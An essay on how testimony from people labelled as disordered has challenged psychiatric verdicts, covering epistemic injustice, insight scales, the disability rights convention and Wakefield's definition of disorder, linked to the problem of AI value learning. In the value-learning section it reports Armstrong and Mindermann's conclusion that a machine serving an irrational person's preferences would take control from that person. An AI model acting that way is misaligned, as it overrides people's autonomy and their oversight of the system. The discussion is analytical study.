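# First-person testimony and advocacy in overturning verdicts of disorder

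## Verdicts of disorder, testimony and the problem of learning values

A pathology verdict is an authoritative judgment that a trait, a condition or a choice is a disorder or a failure of reason. Most such verdicts are psychiatrists' diagnoses, though courts and other doctors deliver them too. The people to whom a verdict applied (the labelled group) described their own lives in public, joined in research about themselves and organised, and in some cases the profession later withdrew or narrowed the verdict. The American Psychiatric Association took homosexuality off its list of mental disorders in 1973, after gay activists had protested at its meetings since 1970. Disabled people in Britain and the United States were building their own organisations by 1972, people who hear voices began to do so in the Netherlands in 1987, and autistic people founded Autism Network International in 1992.

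All these movements relied on testimony, meaning what members of a labelled group say about their own experience, choices and treatment. Doctors and judges have long had to decide how far to believe testimony. Engineers who want to build value learners, AI systems that infer what people want from what they do and say, now face a technical form of the same problem. A value learner has to distinguish the choices that express a person's values from those that are mistakes, and a verdict of disorder is one way to do this.

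### How a label discredits its witness

A verdict of disorder classifies people and also changes how much others believe them. Crichton, Carel and Kidd (2017), in *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, describe a young man whom Crichton, then a medical student, saw on an acute ward in Munich. The man said he was related to the Soviet leader of the day. The consultant took this for a grandiose delusion, and so for evidence of psychosis, but it later turned out to be true. The article takes the term "epistemic injustice" from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who uses it for the wrong of giving a person's word less credit than it deserves because of prejudice about the kind of person they are.

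In a 1974 experiment, Langer and Abelson isolated the effect of the label by showing clinicians the same videotaped interview with a man who had recently applied for a job. They told half the clinicians that he was a job applicant and half that he was a patient. Psychoanalytically trained clinicians rated the "patient" as significantly more disturbed than the "applicant", while behaviour therapists found him fairly well adjusted under either label. Because the experiment used a single tape of one man, it can't establish how large the effect is in general, but it suggests that the label's effect depends on the theory a clinician brings to the interview.

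Psychiatry's term for this discount is "insight", meaning a patient's recognition of being ill and needing treatment. *Dangerous Liaisons?* (Case 2016) traces the idea to the psychiatrist Aubrey Lewis, who in the 1930s defined insight as a "correct" attitude to morbid change in oneself, and to Anthony David, whose 1990 account added compliance with treatment. *Removing Compliance* (Curk, Gurbai and Freyenhagen 2020) examined the main rating scales for insight, which also came to include compliance. On a widely used schizophrenia scale from 1987, a patient who denies ever having been ill or needing treatment, but takes the treatment anyway, scores six out of seven for lack of insight. A patient who holds the same beliefs and refuses treatment scores seven, so acting against one's own beliefs counts as showing more insight.

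Curk and colleagues also quote a remark by David and co-authors that a self-aware healthy person, asked whether they have a mental illness, will answer with an emphatic "no", and that a patient with no insight will give the same answer with the same certainty. Because some ill people do say "yes", a "no" taken alone is, if anything, slight evidence of health. A clinician who reads it as a symptom must already have settled the diagnosis on other grounds. That may be reasonable if those grounds are good, but the denial can't add to them.

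Disbelieving someone because of a diagnosis can have legal consequences. Gurbai, Fitton and Martin (2020), in *Insight Under Scrutiny in the Court of Protection*, surveyed 412 published judgments of the court that rules on the decision-making capacity of adults in England and Wales. Insight played a part in 53 of them, and none defined it. The term could mean accepting a diagnosis, recognising a risk or recognising a need for care. In a 2017 case, an expert said that a woman lacked insight because she had schizophrenia, that this made her refuse to accept information about her earlier self-neglect, and that she therefore could not weigh that information. Judges do not always accept this kind of reasoning. In 2014, one held that a woman who did not accept that she had schizophrenia could still decide for herself whether surgeons should amputate her leg.

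Some of this disbelief may be warranted. The Treatment Advocacy Center (2023), an American advocacy group, cites the standard diagnostic manual, which describes unawareness of illness as typically a symptom of schizophrenia itself, comparable to the unawareness of deficits that can follow brain damage. If that is right, a listener can discount what certain patients say on certain subjects without doing them an injustice. Watts (2024), in *The epistemic injustice of borderline personality disorder*, argues that a diagnosis of depression or obsessive–compulsive disorder tends to raise a patient's credibility, because it legitimises the suffering. But she objects to the borderline label because clinicians can interpret even a patient's rejection of it as a symptom, so nothing the patient says can count against it.

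Writers disagree about where the problem starts. Crichton and colleagues attribute much of it to negative stereotypes, and want doctors to learn about their own prejudices and listen better. Russo (2023), in *Psychiatrization, assertions of epistemic justice, and the question of agency*, writes from experience of psychiatric treatment and blames diagnosis itself, since nobody can force treatment on a person without one. Langer and Abelson's behaviour therapists support the stereotype account, because they heard the label and did not discount the speaker for it. The 2017 court case supports Russo, because a courteous and careful expert with no prejudice could have reasoned in the same way.

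### Four kinds of claim

Members of groups labelled as disordered make several kinds of claims, and a listener can be right to trust one kind and doubt another. For example, a woman who hears a voice might say during one appointment that the voice is loudest at night, that she would keep it even if a tablet could stop it, that it began because of violence at home, and that the clinic should remove the schizophrenia diagnosis from her file.

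Her remark about the night is a report of experience. Nobody else can hear the voice, so she is the best witness to it, though memory and wording can mislead her. She may also keep quiet about it. Crichton and colleagues point out that patients who know the psychiatric services become reluctant to disclose psychotic symptoms because disclosure can lead to detention and compulsory medication.

When she says she would keep the voice, she is endorsing it, which means saying that, on reflection, she stands by a choice or trait of hers. She would be disowning the voice if she called it a problem she wants to be rid of. A sincere endorsement can still change, and it can rest on poor information about the alternatives or on long adjustment to having few of them.

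The remark about violence at home is a claim about causes. She knows what happened to her, but not what would have happened otherwise, and settling that requires comparison with other lives. Clinicians, however, have often treated such claims as signs of illness instead of as hypotheses. *The assessment of insight across cultures* reproduces one set of grades that ranks patients who know they are sick but blame other people or outside factors only third of five, below full insight. Curk and colleagues cite a study that suggests patients' non-medical explanations are often just those of their families, which is a reason for caution in using such grades. The study found that patients' explanations closely matched those of their relatives, who were not ill. Western families talked of stress, drugs and overwork, while immigrant families talked of spiritual forces and religion.

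The request about her file is a demand, so it is neither true nor false. It follows from her other statements only if we add a premise about what the clinic owes her. A doctor might doubt her account of causes and still grant the request, or believe everything she says about the voice and refuse it.

### Planners and rewards

An ordinary example can illustrate the formal version of the problem. Ruth turns down every invitation from her colleagues and spends her Friday evenings at home with a book. She may like quiet and be good at getting it, or she may long for company but be too afraid each time to accept. Her behaviour is the same either way.

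Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a planner-reward pair. The reward, R, is a set of goals, written as a number between −1 and 1 for each action in each situation. The planner, p, is whatever turns goals into conduct, with all its skill and all its biases. Feed R into p and out comes the policy, π, a full account of what the person does in every situation. A pair fits the person when p(R) = π. In these terms a doctor who diagnoses Ruth with social anxiety is making a claim about her planner, and Ruth, if she says she loves her evenings, is making one about her reward. (Some verdicts condemn a desire itself. They amount to saying that the desire is no part of what the person really wants.)

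Researchers already knew that behaviour doesn't uniquely determine goals. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even when an agent is assumed to choose optimally, many different reward functions would produce the same choices. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel research, adds that when a model leaves out some feature of a person's situation, the inferred reward can reflect the person's constraints and beliefs as well as their preferences. For example, if a model omits the steps outside a cinema, it may treat wheelchair users' absence as a dislike of films.

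Armstrong and Mindermann's result is much worse than this. Once the planner is free to vary, any goals fit any behaviour. The proof pairs an arbitrary reward with a planner that ignores its input and always outputs π. More observation does not help, because the argument already assumes the observer knows the policy perfectly. Asking Ruth does not help by itself either, since her answers are part of her behaviour and a strange enough planner will account for them too. Using a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann also show that whatever a machine does on a person's behalf, its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward function consistent with the evidence.

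The natural reply is that nobody believes in planners like that, and that a sensible learner would prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Any pair that fits Ruth must generate her policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum:

- a planner that blindly follows π, with no goals whatever;
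- a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever π dictates;
- the same planner and reward with both signs flipped, so that Ruth always picks what she likes least.

The sign flip also works on sensible pairs. If we reverse all of Ruth's goals in the true account of her, and reverse the planner so that it aims for the worst outcome, the two reversals cancel. Her behaviour is unchanged and the program grows by a few symbols, so we cannot use simplicity to determine whether she loves quiet or hates it.

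The weakest part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is their conjecture that the sensible account of a person is clearly more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that it must contain a mass of detail about human bias, and that people have tried for thousands of years without finding a simple recipe for it. Neither point establishes the conjecture, because human behaviour is also enormously complex, and a complex account could still be the shortest way of generating it. But the sign flip does not depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone fails as a method.

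Economists have encountered a milder version of this problem. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) discusses a set of choices between two goods that can be explained in two ways. If everyone is rational, half the population must value one good highly relative to the other, and half must value it little. If people can be irrational, everyone could instead have the same moderate tastes, with half of them choosing irrationally. The data do not show which population exists, and a policy that serves the first may serve the second badly.

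### Shared judgment as a candidate

To tell which behaviour expresses values and which is error, a value learner needs a normative assumption that can't be derived from observed behaviour. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes that anyone who knows a person's behaviour and how rational they are can deduce their preferences, so whoever decides how rational a person is also decides what their goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person.

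Inferring what someone wants requires assumptions even if an observer can look inside their head. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling Bob's bet at a poker table. She may want to win his money, in which case she estimates the cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing, in which case she reads his manner. Her move is the same either way. An observer who could inspect her reasoning could tell which she wants, but would first have to know that the part they take to be an estimate of the cards really is one, because nothing in a brain is labelled.

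Yet people constantly judge each other's mistakes, and they often agree. The impossibility result applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions they did not get from observation. Common judgment therefore looks like an excellent candidate for the assumptions a machine would need. Many examples of it already exist, and a machine could learn from them without anyone writing down a theory of rationality. Testimony could also serve as a normative assumption if the learner took endorsement as a sign of real goals, but common judgment seems to have the advantage that people would not be judges in their own cases.

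Armstrong and Mindermann themselves list reasons for caution. American and Indian observers explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study of a famous puzzle about gambles, people disagreed over which answer was rational, and some switched sides after hearing an argument. The order of survey questions can change what people say about their own values.

A value learner could at least detect these disagreements, but a firm consensus that later collapses is harder to deal with. A learner trained on American psychiatric opinion in 1960 would have found broad agreement that a gay man's relationships came from a faulty planner. It would have credited him with goals he denied having and tried to help him reach them. His objections would not have corrected it, because the same psychiatric opinion gave it a reason to discount them. Nothing in the data would have distinguished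 this consensus from the one about gambling away the rent, for example.

Agreement among observers shows that they share assumptions, but not that those assumptions are right. This is as true of the consensus after 1973 as of the one before it. Anyone who thinks psychiatrists corrected an error that year, rather than just exchanging one set of shared assumptions for another, needs a reason other than how many people now agree.

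## The view that the labelled person's own word should decide

Anyone who thinks that psychiatrists corrected an error in 1973 could simply point out that gay people had said they were not ill. Many disability activists and former psychiatric patients would consider that reason enough. They think that when professionals and a labelled person disagree about that person's condition, treatment or way of life, the person's own word should decide.

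People who hold this view argue that the labelled person can observe things no one else can, that listeners are prejudiced, and that people learn about an institution from being subject to it. Hardly any of them think that patients are never wrong.

### What only the person can observe

The argument from access runs as follows:

1. Only the person who has an experience or a desire can observe it directly.
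2. Someone who can observe a thing directly is normally the best witness to it.
3. So others should accept what people say about their own experiences and desires, unless they have a particular reason for doubt.

Crichton and colleagues think that patients have exclusive access to many of their desires and beliefs, and that doctors should take their word on these unless there is good reason not to. They grant that people have unconscious desires and can be wrong about themselves. But they add that psychiatry has almost no hard evidence such as blood tests or scans, so psychiatrists diagnose mainly from what patients say and how they behave. General distrust of patients is therefore hard to sustain, because a psychiatrist who thought them unreliable about everything would also have to doubt the diagnosis.

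The argument supports what the woman who hears a voice says about hearing it and wanting to keep it, but not what she says about its cause, so it does not support the whole view. The exception for "good reason" is also open to dispute, because a psychiatrist who believes that schizophrenia keeps patients from recognising that they are ill will count the diagnosis as a good reason.

### Prejudice and missing concepts

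The argument from fairness starts with the listener:

1. Listeners owe a speaker as much credit as the evidence of the speaker's reliability supports.
2. Many listeners give people with a diagnosis less credit than that, because of stereotypes about them.
3. So those listeners wrong the people they doubt, and ought to believe them more.

Miranda Fricker set out the general form of this argument in her 2007 book, *Epistemic Injustice*. In one of her examples, a white police officer stops a black driver and, because of racial prejudice, does not believe that the car is his. Fricker calls this testimonial injustice. Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd extended the idea to physical illness. They argued that doctors often suspect that pain or fear has clouded a patient's thinking, or see the patient as a "moaner". They added that this may be worst when doctors have little to go on except the patient's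 word, as with chronic pain or unexplained breathlessness. With Crichton, they then argued that psychiatric patients are even more vulnerable to this injustice, because the stereotypes about them are stronger.

A much-discussed clinical example concerns J.N., a woman with psychosis who feared that she was losing her husband. Her psychiatrists wrongly took the fear for a delusion. Kidd, Spencer and Harris (2023), in *Epistemic Injustice Should Matter to Psychiatrists*, point out that the doctors gave her too little credit and relied too much on her husband, who had told them that her accusations were delusional.

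Fricker's other kind of injustice, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when people cannot make themselves understood because they, their listeners or the whole society lack the concepts for what has happened to them. Before anyone had the concept of sexual harassment, women who complained of it at work struggled to be heard. In psychiatry, some people who hear voices have described doctors who went through a standard list of questions and would not listen to anything outside it. These patients often had their own ideas, developed in groups whose members discuss spiritual, biochemical and trauma-based explanations side by side. The philosopher Kristie Dotson uses a separate term, contributory injustice, for cases like this, in which a group has the concepts it needs but more powerful people don't adopt them.

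Kious, Lewis and Kim (2023), in *Epistemic injustice and the psychiatrist*, think psychiatrists do not need any of this. Their most important objection is that a diagnosis differs from race or sex. A driver's race has no bearing on whether he knows who owns the car, but a psychiatric diagnosis often has some bearing on whether a statement is reliable. They imagine a depressed patient in an emergency department who denies any recent suicide attempt, though his blood contains a nearly toxic level of a common painkiller and there are marks around his neck. A doctor would be failing this patient by simply accepting his denial.

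Kious and colleagues also complain that the critics generalise from a handful of cases. One, from Crichton and colleagues, is that of a former nun in her fifties whom a hospital detained after the police learned of smoke damage in her house. She had burned incense there for years to keep evil spirits away. A tribunal found that her beliefs fitted her faith and that she showed no sign of psychosis, and it ended the detention. Kious and colleagues agree that the hospital was wrong, but they call this simply bad practice, since a skilled clinician can tell an unusual religious belief from a psychotic one. They suggest that J.N.'s doctors made an understandable mistake and did her no moral wrong, because she really was psychotic and what she said was improbable beforehand. This last point is weak, because marriages fail often enough that a wife's fear of losing her husband is improbable only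 if one has already decided that it is a symptom.

Kidd and colleagues reply that patients still report such treatment despite professional standards meant to prevent it, and that the standards may be part of the problem. They also say that a large literature records these experiences, and cite a survey of it, *Epistemic injustice in psychiatric research and practice*, by Kidd, Spencer and Carel. That literature makes it hard to dismiss the nun and J.N. as isolated cases. However, it does not show how often such treatment occurs, and the fact that it continues under existing standards is not evidence that Fricker's concept would be better at preventing it.

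In *Epistemic justice is an essential component of good psychiatric care* (2023), the psychiatrist Aftab gives the more ordinary example of a patient who comes to a hospital with a serious physical complaint, which the staff attribute to anxiety or depression because of the patient's psychiatric diagnosis. He says this is both bad medicine and an injustice, as racist care is. In a rejoinder, *What does epistemic injustice add?* (2023), Kious, Lewis and Kim accept that such errors are wrong but say they already have an adequate name, "bad clinical reasoning". They note that 127 papers in a medical database used the phrase "shared decision-making" in 2006, the year before Fricker's book, apparently without any need for the idea of epistemic injustice.

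The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Aftab denies that justice requires doctors to believe everything patients tell them, and says a belief should get the credence it merits. Kidd and colleagues know of no scholar in the field who recommends taking all testimony at face value. So the argument from fairness, as its own defenders state it, entitles patients to have their testimony judged accurately, but not to decide the matter themselves.

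The remaining disagreement is over whether clinicians should give patients' testimony extra deference. Aftab thinks that "believe patients", if it ever became a slogan, could work as a corrective for people whom clinicians too often treat as inherently unreliable. Kious and colleagues reject any such deference. Which of them is right depends on how much clinicians unduly discount what patients say, which neither side has measured. Extra deference would make clinicians' judgments more accurate if they generally discount patients too much, but it would introduce error for any clinician who does not. Langer and Abelson's videotape experiment shows how one might measure the discount, though it varied with the clinician's training.

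Kious and colleagues limit their criticism to encounters between doctors and patients. They leave open whether the concept of hermeneutical injustice is useful elsewhere, and they mention the philosopher Anke Bueter, who argues that the people who wrote the current American diagnostic manual committed this injustice by excluding patients from the work. She reasons that diagnoses involve value judgments and that nobody can get them right without knowing what patients experience. The concession matters because the people who write such manuals issue and withdraw verdicts of disorder.

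### What people learn from the receiving end

Bueter's case for including patients can draw on standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy with roots in Marx. He thought that workers were placed to see through ideas that their employers took for the natural order of things. Nancy Hartsock made a similar argument about women in 1983, and Sandra Harding and Alison Wylie were among those who refined it. Applied to psychiatry, it goes like this:

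1. People who run an institution benefit from its assumptions and have little reason to question them.
2. People who are subject to the institution live with the results of those assumptions and have little reason to protect them.
3. So people who are subject to it, if they think critically about how it works, are more likely to notice errors that its managers miss.

The condition about critical thought is essential to the theory. Harding calls a standpoint an achievement, and people do not gain one just by being patients. They may reach it by reading, doing research, or comparing their experiences with those of others in the same position.

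The evidence consists mostly of cases in which outsiders entered a field and noticed problems. Psychiatric patients, for example, objected to the assumption that treatment succeeds when symptoms decline, pointing out that a person can lose their symptoms and still have no friends, no occupation and severe side effects. In 2003, Diana Rose and other researchers who had used psychiatric services themselves reviewed patients' views of electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors induce a seizure with an electric current. They included patients' own accounts and informally published reports, which reviewers usually leave out. They found that a smaller proportion of patients felt they had benefited than earlier reviews had reported, and that memory loss and poor consent were central concerns. People with a grievance may be more likely to write such accounts, so the lower figure is not necessarily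 more accurate. But reviewers could have corrected the neglect of memory loss whatever the right figure was.

Cases like these show that patients can notice what professionals overlook, but not how often this happens, because nobody has kept a matching list of cases where critical patients were wrong and the professionals right.

The requirement of critical thought also creates a difficulty, because somebody has to judge who has met it. Many patients are grateful for their treatment. Judi Chamberlin, an organiser of former patients, thought that many had been talked into believing they deserved what happened to them. She may have been right about them, but a campaigner who dismisses a patient's gratitude as a failure to think critically is doing much the same as a psychiatrist who dismisses a refusal as a lack of insight. If the argument from access is right, both should believe the patient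 about her own feelings, but that does not make her an authority on the hospital.

### From a slogan to a treaty

Disabled activists, many of whom blamed social barriers more than their own bodies for what they could not do, used the slogan "nothing about us without us" to express the authority they wanted. Charlton (1998), in *Nothing About Us Without Us*, says he learned it in 1993 from Michael Masutha and William Rowland, who helped to lead South Africa's organisation of disabled people. The two men used it independently of each other, and both had heard it from an Eastern European speaker at an international conference on disability rights. *Understanding Nothing About Us Without Us*, from the Canadian disability organisation CCRW, links the slogan to an older Polish phrase, "Nic o nas bez nas", and to Nihil novi, the 1505 law that stopped Polish kings from making new laws without parliament's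 consent. The Polish origin is plausible, though Charlton does not say which country the speaker came from.

Read literally, the slogan is a demand to take part in decisions. The Polish parliament could refuse a law, but its refusal did not prove that the law was bad. University of California Press, which published Charlton's book, gives the slogan a stronger meaning, as the conviction of disabled people "that they know what is best for them".

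The demand took legal form in the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, adopted in December 2006. Under Article 12, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and states must give them access to any support they need to use it. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and to act on them, for instance by signing a lease, marrying or refusing an operation. Safeguards must ensure that any measures affecting it respect the person's "rights, will and preferences".

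The treaty's effect depends on who interprets it. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, distinguishes legal capacity from mental capacity, meaning a person's skill at making decisions, and holds that a lack of mental capacity never justifies taking away legal capacity. States had been taking it away on three grounds: that the person had a certain diagnosis, that the person's choice looked harmful, or that the person had failed a test of understanding and weighing information. The expert in the 2017 Court of Protection case relied on a test of the third kind in saying that a woman could not weigh the facts about her self-neglect. Many lawyers regard such tests as the fair alternative to judging by diagnosis. The Committee objects that states apply them to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and that the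 tests rest on the assumption that an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of another person's mind.

The Committee therefore wants states to abolish substitute decision-making, in which someone else decides for a person, and to replace it with support. A disabled person might choose a trusted friend to help with certain decisions, or write instructions in advance for a time when communication may fail, and remains free to refuse help altogether. The Committee also wants forced psychiatric treatment to end, even in a crisis. If nobody can discover what a person wants after serious efforts, those around them must act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than the person's best interests. Suppose a man in a coma has always refused blood transfusions. A doctor who followed the Committee would not give him one, even if it served his medical interests. But the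 doctor would still have to decide which of the man's past words and habits expressed what he wanted and which were slips, the same problem an observer has with Ruth and her quiet Fridays.

The UN Committee's *General comment No. 1* requires states to abolish substitute decision-making, which the 2014 text defined by three features: the person loses legal capacity, someone else can appoint the decision-maker against the person's will, and the decision-maker follows the person's supposed best interests. The corrected version (2018) widened the definition by replacing the "and" that joined these features with "or". A guardian who follows a woman's own wishes therefore still falls under the definition if a court has removed her legal capacity to make even a single decision.

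Several states had rejected this reading before the Committee published it. When Australia ratified the Convention, it declared its understanding that the treaty allows substitute decisions and compulsory treatment as a last resort and subject to safeguards. Canada made a similar declaration and reserved the right to use substitute decision-making even if Article 12 is found to forbid it. The texts are in the treaty collection of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. In *Supported and substitute decision making*, the Australian Law Reform Commission attributes Australia's declaration to disputes over guardianship during the treaty's drafting, and notes that a number of other countries made similar declarations. Among clinicians, Dufour, Hastings and O'Reilly (2018) defend Canada's reservation in *Canada Should Retain Its Reservation on the United Nation's Convention*. The legal study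 *Introduction and Background* argues that, because human rights are indivisible, Article 12 requires support and may also require a substitute's decision in cases of last resort.

The wording of the treaty partly supports these critics. Article 12 does not mention abolishing substitute decisions. It requires measures to be proportional, last for the shortest time possible and be reviewed regularly, and these limits make more sense for measures imposed on a person than for help the person can refuse at any time. The phrase "rights, will and preferences" also covers things that can conflict. For example, someone's will may conflict with their right to life if they refuse food because they believe it is poisoned. The Committee can reply that support also needs limits and review because supporters abuse their position too, and that governments have always described their use of guardianship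 as a last resort.

The CRPD Committee has not softened its position. According to the International Disability Alliance's *IDA's Compilation of CRPD Committee's Concluding Observations* (2025), the Committee told Finland in 2025 to eliminate all forms of substitute decision-making. The same year, it told Canada to repeal a British Columbia law that deems psychiatric patients to have consented to treatment, finding that the law went beyond even what Canada's reservation to the Convention allows.

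Even if a state accepted the Committee's reading in full, the principle that a person's own word should decide would not settle what to do when the person's statements conflict. Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder writes in March that, if she goes three nights without sleep, the hospital should treat her and ignore her protests. In June she has not slept for three nights, and she protests. The Committee says that people may decide for themselves when such instructions take effect, which supports treating her. But it also says that staff must respect a person's decisions at all times, including in a crisis, and this supports accepting her refusal.

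### Having the right to decide and being right

The Committee includes the right to take risks and make mistakes among a person's rights, so it assumes that disabled people can choose badly. It argues on grounds of equality that they should be free to do so, because other adults may refuse surgery or waste their savings without satisfying an assessor. This argument does not depend on disabled people being good judges of their own interests. The judge who in 2014 let a woman decide about the amputation of her leg did not have to agree with her choice, but he did have to find her capable of making it, and the Committee would remove that requirement.

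The view is strongest as a claim about who should decide what happens to one person, and weaker as a claim about who is right. The argument from access supports treating people as good witnesses to their experiences and desires, but not to causes. The argument from fairness supports only giving their testimony accurate credence. Standpoint theory attributes an advantage only to some members of a group, on some questions about institutions.

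A verdict of disorder applies to everyone with a trait, so when those people disagree about it, they cannot all be right. A gay man in 1965 who refused therapy was within his rights whether or not homosexuality was a disorder. Another gay man might have asked for therapy and called his desires an illness. A doctor could respect both men's decisions about their own treatment, but the psychiatric association could not both list homosexuality as a disorder and leave it out of its manual. The same difficulty arises whenever one member of a labelled group speaks about the rest, as the autistic activist Jim Sinclair did in an essay that asked parents not to mourn for their autistic children. Bueter's proposal would include patients when psychiatrists draw up the classification, but the patients would still need a way to settle disagreements among themselves.

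## The view that outside criteria should decide

When members of a labelled group disagree about whether their condition is a disorder, one way to settle the matter is to apply a standard that does not depend on their testimony. Many doctors and philosophers of medicine would apply such a standard even where the members agree. They regard testimony as evidence, often the best available, but they think that whether a condition is a disorder, or a choice is a mistake, depends on facts that the person may not know or may be badly placed to judge.

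The case for outside criteria is easy to make for high blood pressure, which usually causes no symptoms, so a person can feel well and be at serious risk of a stroke. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared survey respondents' reports of their own diseases with their diagnostic test results. The self-reports substantially understated both high blood pressure and lung disease. A doctor who believes the test over the patient in such cases does the patient no injustice. But these results don't show that patients are poor witnesses in general, since Onur and Velamuri note that people's ratings of their overall health reliably predict mortality.

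The economist Amartya Sen makes a similar distinction in an editorial on health statistics. Sen grants that a person's own view is privileged on some matters, especially sensations, but warns that relying on it to assess health care can be "extremely misleading". So someone can accept that patients are the best witnesses to their own experience and still want outside criteria for disorder.

Psychiatrists have few physical tests for disorder, so they need a definition of it to know what to look for. One of the most influential definitions comes from Jerome Wakefield of New York University.

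### Harm and dysfunction

Wakefield proposed in 1992 that a disorder is a harmful dysfunction. A condition has to meet two tests:

- It harms the person, or deprives them of some benefit, by the standards of their culture.
- It results from the failure of some internal mechanism to perform its natural function, meaning the effect that explains why natural selection produced the mechanism.

The heart's natural function, for example, is to pump blood, because ancestors whose hearts did this left more offspring. The heart also makes a thumping noise, but that is not its function.

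Bošnjak (2023), in *Is Autism a Mental Disorder According to the Harmful Dysfunction View?*, shows why the definition needs both tests. A man with an antisocial personality may spend years in prison for what he does, which harms him, but he has no disorder unless some mechanism in him has failed. Homosexuality would not be a disorder even if it involved a dysfunction, because the harm that goes with it comes from other people's hostility.

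Testimony has very little authority over the dysfunction test. A woman's report that she hears a voice is evidence that something has failed, perhaps the mechanism that normally marks inner speech as one's own. But she can't discover by introspection what natural selection shaped that mechanism to do, and her wish to keep the voice has no bearing on the question. Chapman (2021), who defends the idea that autism and similar conditions are differences rather than disorders, concedes that the usual arguments of disability activists show that society causes much of the harm but leave the claim of dysfunction "relatively intact".

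If a woman gets on well with the voice she hears, her testimony counts towards the harm test but has limited weight. According to Wakefield and Conrad (2019), in *Does the harm component of the harmful dysfunction analysis need rethinking?*, social values determine what counts as harm, so her own standards do not settle it. In *Harm as a necessary component of the concept of medical disorder*, they add that harm depends on a dysfunction's typical effects in standard circumstances. On this view, a tumour is still a disorder if a surgeon removes it before it causes trouble. Similarly, her good experience does not show that hearing voices is harmless. Her account is one piece of evidence about how people like her usually fare, and a thousand similar accounts, fairly gathered, would be much stronger.

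The current American diagnostic manual leaves even less room for testimony. Under its general definition, mental disorders are "usually" associated with distress or disability. Amoretti and Lalumera (2019) point out that this wording allows a clinician to diagnose a disorder where there is no harm. A patient's truthful report of no harm therefore does not rule out a disorder under the general definition.

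Wakefield's definition also makes some testimony irrelevant. In 2020 he, David Wasserman and Jordan Conrad applied it to autism in a paper that Bošnjak discusses at length. Some autistic people had argued that autism is essential to who they are, and that autistic people form a community with its own culture. Wakefield and his co-authors replied that both could be true of a disorder, since people with serious illnesses also form communities, many of which seek treatment. This seems logically right, because someone who says that autism is part of her is endorsing it, and a person can endorse a dysfunction.

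It is harder to decide where the harm comes from. Wakefield and his co-authors separate the harm a condition causes by itself from the harm caused by prejudice, as the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer had done when he defended the removal of homosexuality from the manual. They compare autism with aphasia, a loss of language after brain injury. Aphasia harms people mostly in their dealings with others, and would do so however kindly others behaved. The comparison shows that a harm can be social without being anyone's fault, but not how much of the harm in autism is of this kind. That depends on how autistic people fare when others accommodate them.

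### Whose values the criteria contain

Suppose an American psychiatrist had applied Wakefield's definition in 1960. He could easily have believed that sexual desire evolved for reproduction, and that some mechanism had failed in a man who desired only men. The man would then have counted as disordered unless his condition was judged harmless. But the psychiatrist's culture judged the man's life harmful and took the condition itself to be the cause. Wakefield could say that people at the time were wrong about the cause, and they were. But they could not have learned this from his definition, because they would have used their own beliefs to apply it.

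Rachel Cooper, in *On Harm* (2021), complains that Wakefield has said comparatively little about harm, and objects that "whole societies can be wrong in how they evaluate a condition". Philosophers have proposed several solutions. Russell Powell and Eric Scarffe would count a dysfunction as a disease only if people "properly" disvalue it, or would do so. This allows for mistaken societies, but someone still has to decide what is proper. Christopher Boorse, in *Wakefield on harm, health, and homosexuality* (2024), recommends deleting everything Wakefield says about social values. Bošnjak would measure harm by the philosopher George Graham's list of basic psychological capacities, which includes communicating, caring about things and taking responsibility for oneself. Graham derives the list by asking which capacities nobody would want to lack if they did not know what sort of person they would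 be. That is fairer than asking a majority what it dislikes, but the people answering must imagine lives they have not led, and may do so badly.

The dysfunction test also has a problem, especially for anyone who hoped it would be purely factual. Bošnjak argues that evidence about the evolutionary past of most mental mechanisms is unavailable and probably always will be. We can tell what a heart is for without such evidence, but psychiatrists who have to say what natural selection shaped jealousy or small talk to do are likely to start from what most people around them do. A departure from the majority will then look like a failure of function. Some apparent failures may be adaptations. A child in a violent home might become aggressive and distrustful because those traits protect him there, and suffer for them only after he leaves. Chapman instead proposes asking what a trait contributes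 to a group as well as to the individual. This could change the verdict on some conditions, but it requires equally contestable judgments about what groups need.

Critics add that the people who write the criteria have interests and values of their own. *Normative preconditions for the assessment of mental disorder* reports an argument by the psychiatrist and philosopher Bill Fulford that calling a broken leg bad is also a value judgment, but one that goes unnoticed because nearly everyone shares it. People differ much more over emotion, sexuality and belief, which are the matters psychiatrists deal with. Greenberg (2025), reviewing *Defining Mental Disorder*, a book of debates between Wakefield and his critics, observes that it excludes survivors of psychiatric institutions, as well as scholars and activists from Mad Pride, a movement of people who reject shame about their psychiatric histories.

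None of this makes the criteria wrong. A psychiatrist with a stake in a definition can still write a good one, and patients have stakes too. But the critics do show that people who all share a value are unlikely to notice that they have built it into a definition. That is a good reason to let patients help write definitions, as Anke Bueter proposes. A defender of outside criteria can accept this proposal, because a definition that patients helped write would still be a standard independent of any one patient's judgment.

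### The fox and the grapes

A person can also know all the relevant facts about their life and be content with it for a bad reason. In the fable, a fox wants some grapes, finds them too high to reach, and decides they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster made this the model of an adaptive preference, which a person forms by adjusting to restricted options. Robeyns explains in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* that Elster thinks the adjustment happens below awareness, as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting what one cannot have. If Elster is right, the fox is sincere when he says he does not want the grapes, and questioning him more carefully won't help.

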